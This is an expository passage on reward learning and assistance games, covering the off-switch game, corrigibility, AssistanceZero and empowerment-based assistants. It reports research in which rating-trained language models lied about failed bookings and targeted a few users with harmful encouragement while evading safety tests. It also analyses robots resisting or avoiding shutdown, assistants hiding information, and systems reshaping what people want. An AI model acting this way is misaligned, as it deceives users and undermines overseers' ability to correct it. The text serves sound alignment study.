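$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R,$$

is the same for every policy π the learner could follow. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, μ, and the learner is merely finding out those facts:

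$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's learning process can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | Class | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even with both parents, but the answer may depend on whom the child asks |
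| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |

A learner can gain from manipulation even when it can't change the probability of each reward function. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip, and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the reward functions for the two sides, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

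Riggable learning can also lead the child to make a choice that is worse under each reward function taken alone. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 under both functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available after asking the father.

The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that knew the mother would say "banker" still went to ask her before collecting the money, and earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight there. When it knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. Its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked, so going straight for the money seemed to be worth 4.9, although it was worth −0.1 under the reward function both parents would have named.

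Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the reward to something the learner can't affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in the next hour can write its own. If it is told instead to maximise what someone *would have* written had nobody switched it on, its own note is no evidence of what that reward is. This works for any learning process, but somebody has to define the hypothetical case in advance. The researchers also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

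A robot that uses Bayes' rule to learn a fixed θ meets the stricter condition whether it watches Alice, asks her questions or plays a cooperative game with her, because θ is a fact about the world. But its model of how she responds has to include its own effect on her.

### Training on ratings

Some language models learn directly from ratings, without estimating θ. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

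In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and gave better ratings when the model encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

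The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look safer on those tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

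The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the models were small, so the study can't show how often this happens in real products. The result with 2 per cent of users matters most, because it requires only a few real people to give such ratings. Paid raters should be harder to target, since a model usually knows nothing about them, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed.

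### The off-switch game

The cooperative approach gives a robot a reason not to interfere with the person's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest example, a game for studying whether a robot will let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

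Suppose the robot is considering throwing out a pile of papers on Alice's desk. This is worth +10 to her if the papers are rubbish, which has probability 0.6, and −10 otherwise. Switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for Alice to decide and she never makes mistakes, she lets it go ahead when the papers are rubbish and switches it off otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

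The robot would also lose by manipulating her. If it talked her into approving every plan, waiting would be worth only 2 again, because her approval would no longer depend on whether she needed the papers.

More generally, let U be what the action is worth to her and π(U) the probability that she lets it go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

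Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse in expectation than the robot's best alternative, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot waits because her decision contains information about what she wants, so it needs no instinct for obedience. If it thought she pressed the off switch at random, waiting would never be better than its best alternative.

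Real people make mistakes. If Alice makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-p)\times 10 - 0.4\,p \times 10 = 6 - 10p$$

| Alice's error rate | Waiting | Acting at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The advantage disappears at p = 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot is wrong to throw out the papers. The two match because, with equal stakes on both sides, a robot that favours acting should wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch.

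They also analyse a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

where π′ is the slope of π, and a correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions depend strongly on U. The second is what her corrections would cost if they were as random as lightning.

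A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The robot would wait more often, but it would also be worse at choosing what to propose, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The game also ends after one decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Shah considers a robot that does this and stays idle until it knows more. He thinks this outcome is less than ideal but hardly catastrophic, and that really bad outcomes require a robot that is confident in the wrong reward.

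### Confidence in the wrong reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could produce such a robot. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54.

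The faulty robot prefers the risky option whatever it learns about θ, so the person can't change its choice by telling it more about θ. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that shutting down would only reduce its reward. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in these cases lowers the average reward across all cases by 2.5. No strategy can make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

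If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will, if it can, avoid situations in which she could switch it off. A large reward for shutting down makes even working robots shut down. Rewarding it with exactly what it would lose makes it indifferent, but then any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make it do so. Carey concludes that a last resort shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct, and recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify.

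A robot can ignore a correction even without such an error. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, the robot only had to assume that Alice wasn't trying to teach it.

Another objection is that the robot's uncertainty runs out. If the robot gives probability q to the papers being rubbish, and q is at least one half, waiting for an error-free Alice is worth 10(1 − q) more than acting at once. That is 4 when q is 0.6, 0.5 when q is 0.95, and nothing once the robot is sure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system that defers only because it is unsure would do even better to learn all it can from people and then stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips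 in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, asking more questions won't stop it.

Shah replies that this matters only if the system's beliefs about the reward are wrong. If they are right, then by the time it has nothing left to learn, it knows that people don't want to die and want to be happy, and it acts accordingly. In *Human Compatible*, Russell answers that the system should never give any possible reward a probability of zero. Shah thinks that could work in principle, but it may take too much computation, and it is unclear how it would deal with preferences that change.

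Shah's reply is sound for a system with a good prior and a good model of people. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards implies that unlimited data can't make up for a bad model. Carey also wants an off switch to stop a robot that isn't working properly, whereas the switch in the game lets Alice give information to a robot that is.

### When the robot knows more than the person

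The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the robot's plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a robot has code that would delete unwanted files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

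| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for approval, the person should approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The best robot therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

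If the robot could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has observed. But giving the person more, though still incomplete, information or allowing only limited messages sometimes makes the best robot defer less.

A robot that knows more than the person may also hide information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) calls an action *observation-interfering* if it leaves the person with less information than another action that has the same effect on the world. The paper first gives an example in which an assistant that shares the person's reward reveals information instead. The assistant can install some software with or without logging,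 and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, so she gets 0. With a log she runs it only when it will work, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and, unlike Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, reveals its own failures.

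But sharing the person's reward doesn't always lead to openness. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for such an assistant to interfere.

One reason for an assistant to influence a person's choices is to pass on something only the assistant knows. For example, a person may be choosing from a list of software versions, and the assistant can see which ones are compatible with her system but can't tell her. It removes the incompatible ones, so she can pick any version left on the list. If she knows that the assistant filters the list this way, she also learns that the remaining versions are compatible. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if it could send her messages freely, but in practice messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

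The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers, both built for ordinary processing, and the assistant wants to know whether she would prefer one built for graphics. It can make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. The assistant is in effect asking her a question, and this works only because she doesn't know it. The assistant doesn't need to do this if she can tell it what she prefers.

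The third reason is to make the person's decision easier. For example, she may have to choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, she chooses the wrong setting more often when the difference is only 1, and she loses more from this than she gains from choosing more reliably when the difference is 7.

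In a simulated shopping game with five products, the best assistant hid more products as it gained more private information. When the person chose almost at random, it hid all but one product, which raised her reward but left her without a choice.

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. Real users seldom know the policy, so the disguised question would deceive them.

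### Changing what the person wants

All these cases assume that Alice's reward stays the same whatever the robot does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. The robot can then really satisfy Alice by making her easier to please, without faking any evidence.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one costs him 100 by his own judgement, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at 100. If the system maximises

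$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where θ_t is what he wants at step t, changing him pays off by the third step. The original Bob would want the system never to do this, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob would want it always to do so.

Planning over shorter periods doesn't reliably help. A system that looks only one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob, but it would show people clickbait, because the loss of their trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each has a flaw.

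| What the system maximises | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | It can pay to change the person |
| Reward as the person judges it at the end | It can pay to change the person even in a single step |
| Reward as the person judged it at the start | It can prevent the person from changing their mind |
| Reward as the person would have judged it without the system | It can't improve on how the person would have developed alone, and may still change them |
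| Reward at each moment, without altering how the person develops | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Reward from the next step only | It ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Reward as judged by one version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the version |
| An outcome that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as inaction | In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies |

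The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob is right. The same numbers could also describe a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love music. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

### Which incentives remain

A robot that learns only from recordings made before it arrived can't influence its evidence, but one that keeps learning while it acts can. A robot that chooses questions by information gain isn't rewarded for getting a particular answer, so it has no reason to push for one, though it may still gain from asking a misleading question if the answer reveals more information. The cooperative game gives the strongest protection, because the robot can't benefit from distorting its own beliefs about the reward it is trying to maximise. This holds only while the person's reward parameters,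 θ, are fixed and the robot's model of the person is accurate.

| Approach | Incentive it removes | Incentive it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from old recordings, then acting | To stage the evidence | To hold the person to what they wanted when the recordings were made |
| Asking informative questions, then acting | To push for a particular answer | To mislead the person if that reveals more, and to hold them to their early answers |
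| Maximising ratings | None | To flatter, hide failures and target people who are easy to please |
| Cooperative game with a fixed reward | To fake approval or resist a useful correction | To act unasked or hide things when the robot knows more or the person makes mistakes |
| Cooperative game with a reward that can change | To fake approval | To make the person want what is easiest to provide |

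## Whether assistance games can be built for real assistants

The cooperative game's good incentives are useful only if someone can build a system that plays the game well. Hadfield-Menell regards the game mainly as a tool for analysis. Others have tried to build assistants with it and have had some success, but so far only in small artificial worlds.

### What the assistant would have to compute

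To play the game exactly, a robot has to keep a probability for every reward the person might have. That is easy when Alice wants either soup or a sandwich. But suppose she is building a house from blocks, and each of 100 places can hold any of ten kinds of block. Then there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible houses, and no computer could store a probability for each.

The robot also has to plan for what it may learn later. It has to consider what the person might do after each of its actions, how its belief would change in each case, what it should do next, and so on. If the robot and the person each have 100 sensible actions, there are 10,000 combinations for the next step and 10²⁰ for the next five. Malik and colleagues' algorithm makes exact planning much faster, but they tested it on a handful of recipes.

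Finally, the robot needs a model of how a person with a given reward will respond to it. *AssistanceZero* points out that RLHF doesn't require one, because it treats people as a source of feedback rather than as partners in the task.

### Asking by stepping into view

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) avoided explicit beliefs and planning by training two neural networks together, a "principal" and an assistant. The two collected objects on a small grid, and only the principal knew which of two kinds to collect. The pair earned a point for each right object and lost a point for each wrong one, whichever network picked it up. The networks couldn't send messages, so the assistant could learn the target only from how the principal moved. After training, a person would take the principal's place.

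In one version, the pair lost 0.4 points each time the principal moved. A principal working alone scored 1.2 on average. With the assistant, the pair scored 3.6, close to the 4.0 they scored when the assistant knew the target from the start. The assistant did most of the collecting and could learn even from the principal staying still.

In another version, the assistant learned to ask something like a question and the principal learned to answer it, though nobody had programmed them to do either. The two networks were in an L-shaped corridor with a single object, and each could see only the squares next to it. Half the time the assistant already knew the target, so the principal had little reason to use a move to inform it. When the assistant didn't know, it learned to step into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it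 only if they should collect it.

Ten people then played a similar game about collecting lemons or plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a significant improvement, but the assistant and its original partner averaged 4.6. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. When Woodward and colleagues left those games out, people did as well with the assistant as its original partner did. The two networks had apparently developed conventions during training that people didn't share. This is the same problem as with the red and blue buttons, and it arises because the networks learned together without a person. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many different partners.

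### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints

*AssistanceZero* bases the person's side of the game on recordings of real players instead. Its test is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person and the assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, using ten types of block (counting air), and only the person sees the blueprint. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The jobs range from digging out the foundation, which requires little knowledge of the blueprint, to adding the final decorations, which requires a lot.

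The reward for each step is

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

where θ is the blueprint, s and s′ are the building before and after the step, and d counts how many blocks the players would still have to place or break. A correct change therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1.

The researchers first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. The resulting assistant was no help at all. It didn't know the blueprint, so most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and it learned to place hardly any. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

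Their own method separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing out possible moves in advance. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules. An assistant isn't told what the person will do next or whether a block is correct, so a neural network has to predict both. The network uses the game's history to estimate the probability of each block type at each place in the blueprint and of each action the person might take. It also outputs promising actions for the assistant and an estimate of the total reward still to come.

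To choose an action, the assistant imagines taking one, samples a likely response from the person and works out what the building would then look like. It averages the reward over the blueprints it considers possible:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here h is the history of the game and h′ is the history with the imagined step added. The assistant repeats this many times, looking further ahead along the lines of play that seem most promising.

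Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that an empty place should contain stone. Putting stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40 per cent it would be worth −0.2, so the assistant should leave the place alone for now. The network also revises its predictions after each imagined response from the person, so the search accounts for what the assistant might learn by waiting. A robot that learns first and acts afterwards can't plan this way.

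The reward adds up place by place, so the network can calculate the expected reward of a step without a separate probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ blueprints. It needs only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of the ten block types at each of the 1,100 places. Many other goals can't be split into separate parts this way. For example, a sentence that would improve one version of an essay might spoil another.

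The researchers tested each assistant on new houses with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it skipped the search and chose actions directly from the network's output. The search therefore seems to matter during training, and a finished assistant could run without it.

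### Choosing a person to practise with

These results depend on how closely the simulated person resembles a real one. The researchers created eight simulated people and compared them with human players. The table shows three of the eight. A lower prediction error means the model better predicted what real people did when they built alone.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
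| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model in the first row approximates the Boltzmann rule, which much of reward learning relies on. It built far faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Assistants that practised with reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with the other simulated people. The pure imitator, which learned from just 18 games by five players, predicted people best, but its small mistakes added up until it fell far behind real players. The researchers chose the model that combined imitation with planning.

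They then compared their assistant with two others that resemble ordinary AI products. One had learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident about the next action, like software that autocompletes code. The other had also learned to imitate an expert human assistant, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on example answers. These two saved the simulated person four or five of the 245 actions needed to build alone, while the AssistanceZero assistant saved 66.

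The comparison is somewhat unfair to the imitator. It had only about nine games of expert help to learn from, while the AssistanceZero assistant could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers liked. The researchers also didn't test an RLHF assistant, because they thought people would find it hard to judge single actions, such as whether moving left was more useful than moving up.

In the study with real people, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, the AssistanceZero assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game, after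 it built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks and it removed the others. Nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as an instruction, so this is good evidence that the cooperative approach can produce the behaviour its supporters hope for.

Most things people want from an assistant have no formal reward, though, and the task leaves out this major difficulty. Every house has an exact blueprint, so a computer can score each block during training. On TalkRL, Shah described another Minecraft challenge in which designers had to train agents on tasks without a formal reward, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it.

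*AssistanceZero* outlines how developers might apply the method to chatbots. Each message would be an action, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would still get a low reward. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions, since a complex task wouldn't fit into the user's first message.

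This plan depends on a simulated user who behaves like real ones, and that realism made a large difference even in Minecraft. The plan also brings back the problem of writing objectives down, at least for the practice tasks. If a description left something out, the judge would not account for it, and the assistant could learn to neglect it.

### What mathematics can guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee that it finds a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides one for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference θₜ and takes one action, and the assistant responds with one of its own. The paper measures their joint performance by *assistance regret*:

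$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t}, \pi_A^{t}; \theta_t)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and the second is what the two players actually earned. The number α is the share of the best total that the players try to match.

The paper's limit of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, comes from the *maximum coverage* problem. Suppose Alice has three buttons, and the robot can respond to each with one tray from a long list. Each tray suits some of her moods, and the best code assigns the buttons to the three trays that together suit the most moods. In general, guaranteeing more than about 63 per cent of the best possible coverage is known to be computationally intractable.

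Reaching 63 per cent is feasible because of diminishing returns: an extra tray adds less when the other trays already suit more moods. The paper shows that every game of this kind has the same structure, so existing methods can find a good code without checking every pair of policies. With ten moods, ten buttons and ten trays, there would be 10²⁰ pairs.

Alice and the robot also have to arrive at the same code while learning separately. In the paper's solution, she computes a good pair of policies and follows her half, while the robot learns by trial and error which tray works best for each button. The robot has to relearn whenever she changes her policy, so she changes it only about √T times. A learner facing p changes loses roughly √(Tp), so √T changes give the T^(3/4) in the paper's bound. If the two agree in advance on signals for announcing each new policy, the loss falls to roughly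 √T.

Both bounds also grow with the number of actions. If each player had 20,000 actions, about as many as in the Minecraft task, the first bound would guarantee nothing until after about 10³⁴ rounds, and the second until after about 10¹⁷. Actual performance could be much better, and the researchers say the bounds may grow faster with the number of actions than necessary.

The preferences also must not depend on the players' earlier actions. The paper proves that no method works in general without this condition. With three possible preferences and two actions for the person, an adversary who picks each preference in response to earlier rounds can make the players lose an average of at least a sixth of a point per round forever. So the guarantee doesn't cover a robot that changes what Alice wants. It also doesn't cover long tasks with a single hidden goal, such as building a house.

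### Helping without working out the goal

Some researchers try to avoid the problem of inferring rewards altogether. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that a robot should increase a person's *empowerment*, which is how much her actions affect what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between her present action and a future state s⁺:

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = H(a^H \mid s) - H(a^H \mid s^+, s)$$

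The first term measures how unpredictable her action is, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who had seen the result.

Suppose Alice is equally likely to head for the kitchen or the study, but boxes block both doors. She stays in the hall whichever door she tries, so you can't tell from where she ends up which door she tried, and her empowerment is zero. The robot can help her without knowing where she wants to go by moving the boxes. The room she ends up in then shows which door she chose, so her empowerment is one bit.

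The paper proves that, over a long enough period, greater empowerment guarantees people a higher minimum reward on average. The proof assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule, that they can reach every state and that their possible wishes are spread evenly over those states. Real wishes are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants a broken vase, for example. A robot that ignores this discards useful knowledge.

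In tests with a simulated player in the cooking game Overcooked, the empowering assistant did better than one that inferred the player's reward. In a cramped kitchen, the player and assistant together scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 39 with the one that inferred rewards and 69 with one that acted at random. Inferring a reward badly can therefore be worse than acting at random, although the experiment included only one inference method and no real people.

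Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to assistants that suggest code as someone types. Such assistants often write too much and make decisions that the programmer wanted to make herself. Asking her about each decision would interrupt her work. Ellis and colleagues instead train the assistant to write only what is predictable. They cut a finished program off at a random point and take the longest continuation that a language model considers likely enough:

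$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

In this formula, ℓ₁:ₙ is the program so far, i is the number of further tokens, and π̂ is the probability the language model assigns to them. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least 0.80. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.90, so the assistant learns to write them. If two next tokens are then equally likely, adding either would reduce the joint probability to 0.45, so the assistant learns to stop and let the programmer choose.

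Ellis and colleagues had 18 people try this assistant and a standard model whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens. For this study they used a much looser threshold, about 6 per cent. Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would rather use the empowering assistant. It made fewer and shorter suggestions, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent for the standard model. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. Neither assistant asked questions, so the results don't show whether people would have preferred a well-timed question to a shorter suggestion.

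This approach suits programming because so much code is routine. The autocompleting assistant in Minecraft worked on a similar principle but saved only about five actions in 245. Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The decision leaves them with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stand in their way.

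### How a system is trained and how it behaves

Sceptics can point out that the developers of the most widely used assistants didn't use assistance games. They used RLHF, a cruder method in which no person acts alongside the system and the system doesn't explicitly represent its uncertainty about what a particular user wants. *AssistanceZero* acknowledges that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks. Part of the original motivation for them has also weakened. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published their paper in 2016, the most impressive AI systems were programs such as AlphaGo, which had no information about human preferences. Language models learn a great deal about human preferences from text, and users can simply tell them what they want.

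The defenders' best reply is Shah's point that a model trained by RLHF can still behave like an assistant once people use it. The success of RLHF is therefore evidence against assistance games as a training method, but not against using them as a standard for judging assistants.

Still, the training method affects which behaviour a model learns. *AssistanceZero* argues that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because people usually rate one reply at a time. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Over the whole conversation, asking scores 0.9 and guessing averages 0.5. But someone who rates only the first reply might give the question 0.3, because it hasn't helped yet, while a guess would still average 0.5. A model trained on such ratings would learn to guess. Developers could correct this by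 having people rate whole conversations, which doesn't require an assistance game either.

Researchers could test whether a model asks at the right times by removing a detail from a clear request, so that they know the probability q of the likeliest meaning. With the values above, the model should ask if q is below 0.9 and otherwise go ahead. If a wrong guess had a value of −9, for example because it deleted the wrong files, the model should ask unless q is at least 0.99. A user who knew the missing detail would answer any questions, and the score would be the value of the final result minus the penalty for asking. A model couldn't do well on a varied set of such requests by always asking or by never asking. There would be little practical reason to train models by solving assistance games if those trained by ordinary RLHF came close to the best possible score, but a much stronger one if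 they kept guessing when they should have asked.
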